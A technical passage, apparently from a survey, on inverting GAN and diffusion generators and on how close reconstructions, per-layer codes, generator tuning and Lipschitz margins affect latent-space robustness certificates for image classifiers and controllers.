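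The trade-off between accuracy and speed persists in newer GANs. *WarpGAN* (2025), which studies GANs that model faces in 3D, reports that earlier optimisation methods reconstruct images better than encoders but take far longer. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have largely moved away from optimising GAN codes image by image, because it is slow and diffusion models produce better images. Photo editors get closer matches by enlarging the latent space or retuning the generator, but either step changes the set of images a certificate would have to cover.

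### Which generators have a reliable inverse

Gradient descent gets stuck because it uses only local information. An alternative is to work backwards through the generator one layer at a time, and Lei and colleagues show that this is easy if there is only one layer. Suppose the generator computes x = max(Wz + b, 0), where row wᵢ of W and entry bᵢ of b belong to pixel i. Each pixel of a generated image then gives one condition on the code:

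wᵢ·z + bᵢ = xᵢ if xᵢ > 0
wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≤ 0 if xᵢ = 0

Finding a z that meets all the conditions is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For the L-shaped generator and the image (0.6, 0), the conditions are z = 0.6 and −z ≤ 0, which give the code without a starting guess.

With two layers, the values between the layers and the pattern of units at zero are both unknown. The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. The set of correct codes can also have gaps, which the solution set of a linear program cannot. Lei and colleagues give a small two-layer network that maps both (−1, 1) and (1, 3) to the output 1, but maps the code halfway between them, (0, 2), to 2.

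They go on to prove that deciding whether an exact code exists is NP-complete for two-layer networks if every entry of the code must be 1 or −1, and for four-layer networks if the entries can be any real numbers. NP-complete problems include many famous puzzles, and a fast algorithm for one of them would solve them all. The proof builds a generator out of a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and −1 for false, and take the statement "a or b or not c". The unit

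max(−a − b + c − 2, 0)

equals 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to make the statement false. In every other case it equals 0. A second layer adds up one such unit for each statement in the puzzle, so the output is 0 exactly when all the statements are true. Anyone who can find a code for the output 0 has solved the puzzle. For real-valued codes, extra units force every entry to act as a 1 or a −1.

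Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) show in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, exact inversion takes about 2ⁿ steps for some four-layer generators with n inputs. The hypothesis is a conjecture that, for puzzles with n variables and long enough statements, no algorithm does substantially better in the worst case than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

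Exact inversion matters little for photographs, which almost never have an exact code. The more useful problem is to decide whether any code has a residual below δ, and Duman Keles and Hegde prove the first lower bounds for it. The bounds depend on the norm

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

For odd p, such as the sum of absolute differences (p = 1), the search again takes about 2ⁿ steps for some generators under the same conjecture. For even p, including Euclidean distance (p = 2), a weaker conjecture gives a bound of 2ᶜⁿ for some positive constant c. The paper proves the even case for codes made of zeros and ones, and states the extension to real-valued codes without writing out the proof. Its theorems do not cover the maximum norm, the usual choice for pixel balls.

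These results rule out a method that is fast for every generator and every image. They do not show that typical photographs are hard to invert, because the proofs use generators that encode logic puzzles, and a generator trained on roads may have a much simpler structure. The bounds also grow with the number of inputs, which is sometimes small. The aircraft generator of Katz and colleagues has four inputs, so a grid of 100 values per input has 100 million codes, and a computer can generate an 8 by 16 pixel image for each one. A verifier can also search such a small space exhaustively. The same grid would have 10¹⁶ codes for SEVIN, which has eight inputs.

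Lei and colleagues prove that a layer-by-layer method can recover the exact code in polynomial time if the generator produced the image, every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. About half the units in a random layer are positive, and each positive unit gives an equation. A layer with 20 inputs and 100 units therefore gives about 50 equations, which is enough to determine the 20 unknowns. In tests on random networks with 250 hidden units, this approach recovered every code for up to 109 inputs, while gradient descent failed every time from 60 inputs on.

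Trained generators violate most of these assumptions. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and the last hidden layer often has more units than the image has pixels. Many generators also end in a curved function such as tanh instead of a rectifier. If the noise in the image is small, a version of the guarantee still holds, but the possible error in the code grows by a constant factor with every layer. The distance from a photograph to the generator's range also may not be small.

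Aberdam and colleagues replace the assumption of random weights with one about how many units are active, meaning not at zero. Suppose two different inputs to a layer, each with at most s active entries, gave the same output. Their difference would have at most 2s nonzero entries, and W would map it to zero. This is possible only if some set of at most 2s columns of W is linearly dependent. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark of W, so the input is unique among equally sparse ones if

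s < spark(W)/2

Aberdam and colleagues apply this condition backwards through the layers, counting only the active units. They also require the first layer to have enough active units to determine z. For random weights, the condition means that the number of active units must at least double from one hidden layer to the next.

The theorem is more relevant than the result for random weights because it applies to trained weights and to any search method. But checking whether it holds can require examining an enormous number of column sets, and the answer depends on the image, since different images activate different units. It also guarantees only that no other code meets the same sparsity conditions, and a unique best code can still be hard to find by gradient descent. The theory and experiments cover fully connected layers, whereas most image generators use convolutions. On the GAN for handwritten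 digits, a layer-by-layer algorithm based on these ideas did almost as well as one given the true list of active units. It took about 75 seconds for all 512 digits, compared with 30 seconds for gradient descent.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of, say, 50 steps. In a deterministic version called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), the starting noise determines the final image, so that noise serves as the latent code. Inversion means running the steps backwards from a photograph to the noise.

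Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one generation step, from the noisier image xₜ to the cleaner image xₜ₋₁, as

xₜ₋₁ = m xₜ + n ε(xₜ)

Here ε(xₜ) is the network's estimate of the noise, and m and n are known numbers that depend on the step. Solving for the noisier image gives

xₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − n ε(xₜ)) / m

The unknown xₜ appears on both sides of this equation. The standard method, DDIM inversion, feeds the network xₜ₋₁ in place of xₜ, on the assumption that one step changes the noise estimate very little.

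In a one-pixel example with m = 1, n = −0.1 and ε(x) = x², a generation step takes 1 to 0.9, but DDIM inversion takes 0.9 back to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.981 instead of 1. The next inversion step starts from this wrong value and adds its own error. Zeng and colleagues found that the approximation is worst at the start of the inversion, where the image contains almost no noise, and that using 1,000 steps does not fix this. *BiFM* (2026) adds that the error is large in models that generate an image in only a few steps, because each step changes the image more.

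Fixed-point methods reduce the error by putting each estimate back into the formula. In the example, the second estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.981² = 0.996 and the third is 0.999. The estimates converge if the network's output changes slowly enough, but they can fail to converge otherwise. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) applies a fixed-point method to 7,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated, using a setting that makes the images follow their text prompts closely. Some reconstructions were nearly exact and others failed severely, although every image had an exact code.

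A method can reconstruct an image well without finding its original code. Zeng and colleagues generated faces from known noise and inverted them with five methods. They measured the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed faces, between the true and recovered codes, and between the original face and one generated from a code halfway between the two codes. For two unrelated codes, the mean squared error would be about 2.

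| Method | Seconds per image | Error of the reconstruction | Error of the code | Error of the halfway image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 1.5 | 0.029 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| pix2pix-zero (DDIM inversion with a noise correction) | 3.3 | 0.033 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| AIDI (fixed-point) | 15 | 0.00002 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| ReNoise (fixed-point with a noise correction) | 32 | 0.00002 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Gradient descent for the first step, then fixed-point | 76 | 0.00002 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

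The fixed-point methods reproduce the faces almost perfectly, but their codes are further from the true ones than those of DDIM inversion, and the halfway images are often corrupted. On bedrooms and churches, the fixed-point methods recovered better codes than DDIM inversion, so the pattern depends on the generator. An inaccurate code matters most when the photograph is an anchor image, since the certified region then consists of codes around the recovered one. If some of those codes produce corrupted faces, the verifier has to prove the property for corrupted faces too, and the user could not detect this from the anchor's residual. Diffusion models are still much larger than the generators that verifiers handle, but an anchor code from any search could have the same problem.

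Real photographs add a further error because Stable Diffusion compresses an image with an autoencoder and runs the diffusion steps on the compressed version. Even a perfect inversion of those steps leaves the autoencoder's error. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares inversion methods on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes and reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where higher is better. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, this ratio equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so 20 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10 percent and 40 dB to 1 percent.

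For Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM inversion scored 14.1 dB, a typical error of about 20 percent. A fixed-point method scored 26.6 dB, an error of roughly 5 percent, and the autoencoder alone scored 26.75 dB. A method's score can change sharply between models. BELM came within 0.04 dB of the autoencoder on version 1.5 but scored only 19.0 dB on version 2.1, where the autoencoder scored 30.1 dB. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the best method scored 32.5 dB, a typical error of 2.4 percent.

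The method of Chen, Liu and colleagues exceeds the autoencoder's score, which they call an upper bound. It adjusts the compressed image by gradient descent before inverting the diffusion steps, which raises the score on version 1.5 to 28.1 dB. A loss that compares only pixels raises it to 29.2 dB, but the images lose texture. The decoder can therefore produce closer matches than it does from the encoder's codes, so part of the autoencoder's residual was search error by its encoder. The same could be true of any certificate pipeline that takes its codes straight from an encoder.

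Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) reports 29.7 dB for DDIM inversion on photographs from the same collection, over 15 dB more than Chen, Liu and colleagues report. It also includes a photograph for which ReNoise returned a completely black image.

Run times vary just as widely. *InverFill* (2026), which fills in missing parts of images, needs 0.74 seconds with a learned one-step inversion and 4.32 seconds with 50 steps of DDIM inversion. *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025) reports run times of 3.4 and 165 seconds for two methods that optimise one image at a time, and its own learned inversion is about 275 times faster than the slower one. *FlowOpt* (2025) optimises the starting noise through the whole chain of steps at once and gets the most accurate reconstructions across a wide range of computing budgets. An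 encoder is fast enough to check images from a moving vehicle, but a search that takes a minute or more is practical only for preparing anchor images.

### What a large residual can mean

Anyone who has the code can confirm that the residual is small by generating the image and measuring its distance to the photograph, regardless of how the code was found.

A large residual could be search error or representation error. The two are hard to tell apart because, as the hardness results show, ruling out every code can take exponential time. Bau and colleagues' hybrid method still made errors on generated images, so they could not tell whether its errors on photographs came from the generator or from the search.

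They got around this by making the search easier. They split the generator into a few early layers and a remainder, G_f, and searched for the best input to G_f instead of the best code. G_f can produce every image that G can, and others as well, so

distance from x to the range of G_f ≤ distance from x to the range of G ≤ residual of any code

If G_f cannot closely reproduce a photograph, neither can G, however good the search is. The search through G_f was more than 99 percent accurate on generated images, so the researchers attribute large errors on photographs to the generator. This accuracy is strong evidence for their conclusion but not proof, because the search could still do worse on photographs.

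They found with this method that GANs tend to leave out whole objects. They first used a network to label each pixel of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images with one of 336 object classes. A GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. They then reconstructed photographs that contained these objects. The reconstructions showed the scenes without those objects, rather than with badly drawn versions of them. In one, a dining table with a white cloth became something like a bed with a white sheet. StyleGAN, the newest GAN they tested, matched the real bedrooms much better but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

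For a certificate about driving, a missing person is much worse than a slight blur over the whole image, but the residual may not reflect this. Suppose a reconstruction is perfect except that a pedestrian who covers 1 percent of the picture is missing, and the pixels there are wrong by half the brightness range. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which gives a score of 26 dB. That is close to the average score of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder on ordinary photographs. Anyone who relies on such a score should also run an object detector on the photograph and its reconstruction, and compare the objects it finds in each.

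## Closer reconstructions that change what was verified

An ordinary search often leaves too large a residual for photo editing, where people notice at once if a face looks like someone else's. Researchers have reduced the residual mainly by lengthening the code, adjusting the generator's weights, or adding a second route by which image detail reaches the output. Each of these methods can reproduce a photograph almost exactly and still leave it outside the proof, because the verified generator G no longer produces the image from a code in C. The papers on these methods do not discuss latent-space certificates, so the consequences for certificates are inferred from how the methods work.

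### A separate code for each layer

Most of this research uses StyleGAN, a family of GANs that produce realistic faces. In a StyleGAN generator, a mapping network turns a random vector z into a code w of 512 numbers, and a synthesis network turns w into an image. Every layer of the synthesis network receives its own copy of w. The codes that the mapping network produces form the space W.

The copies are normally identical, but a search can also adjust them separately. A generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images uses 18 copies, so the search can then adjust 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers instead of 512. Researchers call this larger space W+, but Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that the name has two meanings. Sometimes each of the 18 codes must be one that the mapping network could produce, and sometimes each can be any 512 numbers.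 The extra freedom makes reconstructions considerably closer. In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) inverted 1,000 portraits by optimisation and got a mean squared error of 0.08 in W and 0.043 in W+.

If each pixel in the two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) gets its own code, the generator becomes (z₁, 2z₂) and can reconstruct every two-pixel image exactly. The original generator corresponds to the diagonal z₁ = z₂, and the certificate covers the part of the diagonal from 0 to 0.5. Image b = (−0.3, 1.0), which the classifier gets wrong, now has the code (−0.3, 0.5) and a residual of zero. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to b because b's code is off the diagonal.

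A proof over a larger region can cover some of the new codes. Suppose the region contains every code (z₁, z₂) whose coordinates lie between 0 and 0.5 and differ by at most r. The score, 1 + z₁ − 2z₂, is at least 0.5 − r on this region, so the proof succeeds for any r below 0.5, but a larger r reduces the guaranteed margin. With r = 0.3, the region covers image a = (0.2, 0.9), whose code is (0.2, 0.45), but not image b.

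A certified region in W can span very few of the space's dimensions. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) certify face recognition networks against changes in pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They move a code w only along five attribute directions, with a separate limit for each, so the region is a five-dimensional slice of a 512-dimensional space. A W+ code whose 18 parts differ lies outside every such region, however large the limits are.

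For an anchor image, the repair can take fairly little computation. The verifier needs a new proof around the W+ code, but if the region is a segment in one direction, the proof has one free variable whether the code has 512 entries or 9,216. Verifying a region before the images arrive is much harder, because the region has to allow for differences between layers that aren't known yet. In the worst case all 9,216 entries vary, and halving each range once would give 2⁹²¹⁶ pieces.

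### Close matches that respond badly to edits

A W+ code can be a poor anchor even with a new proof. Tov and colleagues generated a car from a code in W, then inverted the picture into W+ to get a second code for nearly the same picture. Edits to the W code produced convincing cars, while the same edits to the W+ code produced warped ones.

Researchers have described a general trade-off between distortion (the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction) and editability (how good the images look after a change to the code). Codes far from W reproduce photographs more closely, but the images look worse after edits, probably because StyleGAN was trained only on codes from W.

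Tov and colleagues compared two encoders that both return 18 codes per image. The plain encoder is trained only to reproduce the photograph. The other, e4e ("encoder for editing"), returns one base code and 17 offsets. Its training adds a penalty that keeps the offsets small and another that uses a discriminator to keep each code similar to those in W. On test portraits, the average distance between an image's 18 codes and 18 copies of their mean was 325 for the plain encoder and 20 for e4e. The researchers then showed 87 people pairs of images, one from each encoder, and asked which looked more realistic.

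| Images | Squared error, plain encoder | Squared error, e4e | Preferred e4e's reconstruction | Preferred e4e's edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 0.05 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.11 | 0.16 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

People clearly preferred e4e's edits, although its residuals were larger for faces and horses. For cars, the residuals were equal. The evidence depends heavily on these human judgements because the two automatic measures of realism often conflicted. On edited faces, the plain encoder did better on one and e4e did better on the other. The participants also judged only realism, so their preference doesn't show that the edits made the intended change.

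Roich and colleagues found that the same pose edit turned faces by 15 degrees when applied to codes in W but only 11 degrees in W+. If a user calibrates the direction in W and then certifies "turns of up to 15 degrees" around a W+ anchor, the proof covers turns of only up to about 11 degrees. The anchor's residual would not reveal the discrepancy.

In another test, Tov and colleagues drew 5,000 codes from W, generated a face from each, and encoded the faces again. The plain encoder's codes were on average 365 away from the originals, and e4e's were 58 away. A check of whether the encoder's code for a new image is in C could therefore reject faces that a certificate in W covers exactly, and the plain encoder would make this more likely.

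Users can also test a direction before they certify it. Tov and colleagues encode a photograph, apply an edit, generate the edited image, encode that image, undo the edit, and compare the resulting code with the first one. With perfect inversion, the two codes would be equal. For faces, the average difference was 55 with the plain encoder and 22 with e4e. Some of the gap between the encoders may exist because the plain encoder's codes are more spread out.

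In *Overparameterization Improves StyleGAN Inversion*, Poirier-Ginter, Lessard and colleagues (2022) argue that the trade-off comes from enlarging the latent space after training. They instead trained a StyleGAN from scratch with 512 codes of 512 numbers each. The codes share a random component, without which training did not work well. They inverted 100 portraits and measured the error with LPIPS, which compares network activations instead of pixels. The error was 0.185 for an ordinary StyleGAN in W+ and 0.070 for theirs.

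To test editability, they generated 4,950 images, one halfway between each pair of portraits, and compared their distribution with that of real portraits. The two generators scored almost the same, 53.0 for the ordinary one and 53.5 for theirs (lower is better). When they also gave each layer of their generator separate codes after training, the reconstruction error fell to 0.033, but the score for the halfway images worsened to 57.6. This supports their explanation, although halfway images are only one kind of edit. Training their generator took about 6 percent longer and used about a quarter more memory, and its randomly generated images were somewhat less realistic.

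For certificates, the advantage is that the region can lie in the space on which the generator trained. The new code has 262,144 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the 256 by 256 pixel images, so the argument that a generator with few inputs has a range without volume no longer applies. The reconstructions were still not exact, however. A disadvantage is that each photograph has many more codes. When Poirier-Ginter and colleagues inverted the same photographs repeatedly from random starting points, without constraints on the code, images interpolated between the results varied more than with an ordinary StyleGAN. The set of variations that an anchor certificate covers is therefore more arbitrary.

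Diffusion models have a similar trade-off. *SSI-DM* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to the photograph before inversion. With too little noise, the reconstruction has visible artefacts, and with too much it looks realistic but drifts from the original, so the paper recommends a level in between. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) describes the conflict between faithful reconstruction, editability and speed as persistent, and proposes editing without inversion.

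### Tuning the generator to one photograph

Roich and colleagues keep the code in W and change the generator instead. Their method, Pivotal Tuning, has two steps:

1. Search W for a code whose image resembles the photograph. This code is the pivot.
2. Keep the pivot fixed and adjust the generator's weights by gradient descent until the pivot produces the photograph.

"Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images" finds a latent code that approximates the photograph, then fine-tunes the generator so that the code reproduces it more closely. The mean squared error on portraits falls to 0.014, about a third of the error from inversion in W+, and the pose edit still turns faces by almost 15 degrees. The process takes less than three minutes per photograph.

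This is an excellent result for photo editing, but the tuned generator is a different function from the one in the proof. In the two-pixel example, the pivot for image a is 0.4. Changing the generator's weights from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 2.25 makes it reproduce a exactly. The score on generated images changes from 1 − z to 1 − 1.75z, so its minimum on C drops from 0.5 to 0.125. A new proof would succeed, but with a quarter of the margin. For image b, the pivot is 0.34, the weights become −0.88 and 2.94, and the score becomes 1 − 3.82z, which is negative for every z above 0.26. The property therefore fails on almost half of C, although the certificate still holds for the original generator.

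Most of the improvement in the residual comes from the new weights. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports a squared error of 0.099 for the pivot alone and 0.013 after tuning. Quoting the second figure alongside a proof about the original generator would understate the relevant error more than sevenfold. Searching longer for the pivot reduces the error but makes edits worse. Mao and colleagues instead train an encoder first in W, then in W+, then in W again, which lowers the pivot's error to 0.066.

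Tuning also changes the images the generator produces from other codes. To limit this, Roich and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the old and new generators' outputs at random codes a fixed distance from the pivot. The penalty greatly reduces these changes, but it is computed only at sampled codes, so it gives no guarantee. It also helps little with an anchor certificate, because that certificate's region surrounds the pivot, where tuning is supposed to change the images.

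Small changes to a generator's weights can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022) tuned a generator so that its image looked realistic and stayed close to a photograph but fooled a classifier. On 3,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals, one classifier's accuracy fell from 77.1 percent to 57.7 percent. People named the correct class for 90 percent of the altered images, compared with 95 percent of the originals. This is a worst case, since ordinary Pivotal Tuning does not optimize for misclassification. But it shows that a classifier's output can change even when the code is fixed and the image closely resembles the photograph.

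The direct remedy is to verify the tuned generator joined to f. Tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, so this takes about one ordinary proof per photograph, plus the tuning time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to speed up repeat proofs by starting the verifier from the splits that worked for the old network. The speedup for a tuned generator would presumably depend on how far its weights had moved.

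One can also prove the property for many tunings at once. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval, so one proof covers every network whose weights stay inside the intervals. In the two-pixel example, if each weight may move by up to 0.4, the score on C is at least 1 − 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the proof succeeds. Tuning to image a moves one weight by 0.5, so it would still need its own proof. Wider intervals give looser bounds, and in a generator with millions of weights the intervals might have to be too narrow for useful tuning.

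### Passing detail around the code

Another approach keeps the original weights and gives the generator a second input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing*, first use e4e to get a code and a rough reconstruction. They subtract the reconstruction from the photograph, which leaves the missing details, such as the background, make-up and shadows. A second encoder turns this difference into two sets of numbers, gᵢ and hᵢ, for each of the early layers. If Sᵢ is what layer i would normally compute from the code w and the previous layer's output Fᵢ, the new output is

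Fᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ · Sᵢ(Fᵢ, w) + hᵢ

The method has a mean absolute error a third lower than e4e alone and about the same as Pivotal Tuning, but it takes 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 283 for Pivotal Tuning.

The same code w now gives different images when the details differ. A certificate for G covers only the case in which every gᵢ is 1 and every hᵢ is 0. The details can also end up in the wrong place. If an edit turns the head, an earring has to move with it, so Wang and colleagues train an alignment network to shift the details. Without this network, edited images have obvious artefacts, and even with it the method can fail when the viewpoint changes a lot.

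More recent methods let even more information bypass the code. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) computes a map of features from the photograph and adds it at the generator's ninth layer. With the code replaced by zeros, the feature map alone still preserved fine details. A module called the Fuser adjusts the map for each edit. The paper's comparison on portraits shows how much the residual has fallen, and the last column lists what a certificate would have to cover in each case.

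| Method | Squared error | Seconds per image | What the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | 0.047 | 0.034 | The original generator, with separate codes for each layer |
| High-Fidelity GAN Inversion | 0.021 | 0.072 | The generator, the alignment network and the detail encoder |
| Pivotal Tuning | 0.008 | 124 | A new generator for each photograph |
| MambaStyle | 0.001 | 0.023 | The generator and the Fuser, with the photograph's features |

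MambaStyle also scores well on Lopez and colleagues' measure of edit quality, which suggests that the trade-off has weakened. But as they describe it, the measure compares each edited face with the same face before editing, so an edit that changed nothing would get the best score.

*DirectEdit* (2026) applies a similar idea to flow models, which are related to diffusion models and also build images in steps. It uses residuals to keep each generation step on the path that the inversion took, so the only remaining error is the autoencoder's. The starting noise alone no longer determines the image, so a proof over a region of starting noise would also have to include the residuals.

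Restoring the certificate requires including the side channel in the verified network. For a fixed anchor image, the difference between the photograph and its first reconstruction is constant, but the alignment network in Wang and colleagues' system also needs the rough version of the edited image. The verifier would therefore have to follow each edit through the generator, the alignment network, the detail encoder, the generator again and f. Lopez and colleagues count 251 billion multiplications and additions per image for this system and 126 billion for e4e, so producing one image takes about twice as much computation. The computation needed for a proof would probably more than double, because bounds get looser with every layer and both factors in each product gᵢ · Sᵢ change with the edit. For MambaStyle, the verifier could leave out the encoder, whose output is constant for a given photograph,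 but would still have to include the Fuser.

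## How much residual a certificate can tolerate

If the generator stays the same as in the proof, most photographs will have a residual, and the proof has to allow for it. Premise 1′ therefore requires f to give an allowed output on every image within δ of G(C). A verifier that can prove which class scores highest on G(C) can usually also prove by how much, and that margin is enough to compute a δ.

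### From margin to distance

Write M(x) for the margin of the correct class on an image x. Suppose a verifier has proved that M(G(z)) ≥ m for every code z in C. Suppose also that M changes by at most L per unit of image distance:

|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of M. For any real image x and any z in C, it follows that

M(x) ≥ M(G(z)) − L ‖x − G(z)‖ ≥ m − L ‖x − G(z)‖

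The last expression is positive whenever the residual is below m/L. Every real image closer than m/L to a certified image therefore gets the same class as that image.

In the two-pixel example, the score 1 + x₁ − x₂ serves as the margin. It is at least 0.5 on G(C) and changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the bound m/L is 0.354. Image a has a residual of 0.224, so the bound covers it. Image b has a residual of 0.716, so the bound doesn't cover it, and the classifier gets it wrong. Image c also has a residual of 0.716, so the bound doesn't cover it either, even though its score is 1.62, because the bound depends only on the residual's length, not its direction. Image d's code lies just outside C, but the image is 0.112 from the nearest image in G(C), so the bound covers it.

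Suppose an encoder returns the code 0.2 for image a, instead of the best code, 0.4. The reconstruction is (0.2, 0.4) and the residual is 0.5, which is more than 0.354, so the uniform bound fails. But the margin at this reconstruction is 0.8, which allows a distance of 0.566, so a bound based on the local margin succeeds.

Computing the local margin requires running f on the reconstruction, but anyone who has the photograph could run f on the photograph itself instead. The user can get much of the same benefit in advance by splitting C and recording a separate margin for each piece. For codes from 0 to 0.25, the margin is at least 0.75 and the radius is 0.530, which is enough for image a, whose code is 0.2. Verifiers that split the region already compute such bounds.

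The inequality holds for every z in C, so it does not matter how the user found the code. When the user tests an image against a finished proof, a bad search makes the residual larger, and the user may reject an image that a better code would have covered. But a bad search can never lead the user to accept a misclassified image, provided that the code is in C and the measured residual is below the radius. If the image is instead an anchor, a bad code puts the certified region in the wrong place, even with a residual check.

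A controller has no winning class, so the same reasoning instead widens the proved range of outputs. Suppose f's distance estimate lies between 4.8 and 5.2 metres on all of G(C) and changes by at most 2 metres per unit of image distance. For a photograph with a residual of 0.1, the estimate must then lie between 4.6 and 5.4 metres.

### How fast the margin can change

Most classifiers compute several scores, and results about them usually bound the whole list of scores at once. Suppose the list changes by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the distance within which no image can get a different class from x as

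margin at x / (√2 K)

The factor √2 arises because a change of length K in the list of scores can lower the leading score by K/√2 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which shrinks the margin by √2 K. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) contains an early version of this formula. For the maximum norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that improving on these factors requires knowing more about the network than K.

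A large margin is of little use if K is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, around a small photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid L for this network must be at least 146. A network designed to have K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

The simplest way to get a valid K is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave the image unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this problem by building the network mostly from operations that preserve distances, for which the product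 is tight. This requires training a new classifier. It also rules out the standard attention layers used in many modern image models, because Brau and colleagues note that these have no Lipschitz constant unless their inputs are bounded.

For an existing classifier, the user can tighten the bound by treating each competing class separately, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does. Suppose the correct class leads class B by 2 and class C by 3, and these leads change by at most 10 and 20 per unit of distance. Dividing the smaller lead by the larger rate gives a radius of 0.1. Treating the classes separately gives 0.2 for B and 0.15 for C, and the radius is the smaller of the two, 0.15.

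The constant also needs to hold only near the certified images. Let L_ρ be the fastest rate at which M changes within ρ of G(C). The guarantee then extends to the smaller of ρ and m/L_ρ. Suppose the margin starts at 0.5 and, in the worst direction, falls by 1 per unit up to a distance of 0.3 and by 5 per unit after that. The global constant is 5, which gives a radius of 0.1. The local constant for ρ = 0.3 is 1, which gives a radius of 0.3.

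Any value used for L must be an upper bound. Estimating L from the steepest change among sampled images gives a value that is too low, so the radius is too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to compute a layer's constant, has the same problem if it stops early, because it approaches the true value from below. They also describe a certification program that declared a model robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits. Researchers then found more misclassified images within that radius than this figure allows.

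### Verifying a thickened set

Instead of bounding the slope, the user can ask the verifier to prove the property for everything near the generated images:

f(G(z) + d) ∈ Y for every z ∈ C and every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

This is premise 1′ with δ = ρ. The verifier takes d as extra inputs, one for each colour value, and a linear layer adds it to G(z). The proof does not need L, so it can hold for a larger ρ than the Lipschitz bound allows. In the last example, the margin is 0.2 at a distance of 0.3 and reaches zero at 0.34, so a complete verifier could prove the property for any ρ below 0.34.

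The two-pixel classifier is linear, so its Lipschitz bound is already exact. Thickening gives the same Euclidean radius as that bound, 0.354. In the maximum norm, d can lower the score by up to 2ρ, so the proof succeeds for any ρ below 0.25. Image a differs from its best reconstruction by −0.2 in one pixel and 0.1 in the other, so this proof covers it as well.

Including d makes verification harder because it adds an input for every pixel value. The aircraft generator of Katz and colleagues has four inputs and makes images with 128 pixels, so the thickened problem has 132 inputs. For a 64 by 64 colour image, d adds 12,288 inputs. Splitting every input range is then impractical, so the verifier has to split on the units inside the networks. Its bounds are also looser from the start because every pixel can vary.

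*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* gives some idea of how much looser the bounds can get. For four simulated control tasks, it compares a generator that takes only the physical state with a conditional GAN that also takes two free numbers. With the same verifier, the GAN's bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times wider. These ratios do not carry over directly to a single image, because the two generators also differ in training and accuracy, and the bounds build up over 20 time steps. But a thickened set has a free number for every colour value, far more than the GAN's two.

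A thickened set also contains a pixel ball of radius ρ around every generated image. If the classifier misclassifies any image in any of these balls, the property is false, and a better verifier can only confirm that it is false.

No published verifier appears to combine changes to the latent code with changes to the pixels in this way for a learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) verifies an aircraft landing controller using a generator calculated from the camera's geometry. It lists as a limitation that it does not account for image noise, and calls for generators with provable error bounds. Such a bound would establish premise 2′ for every image at once.

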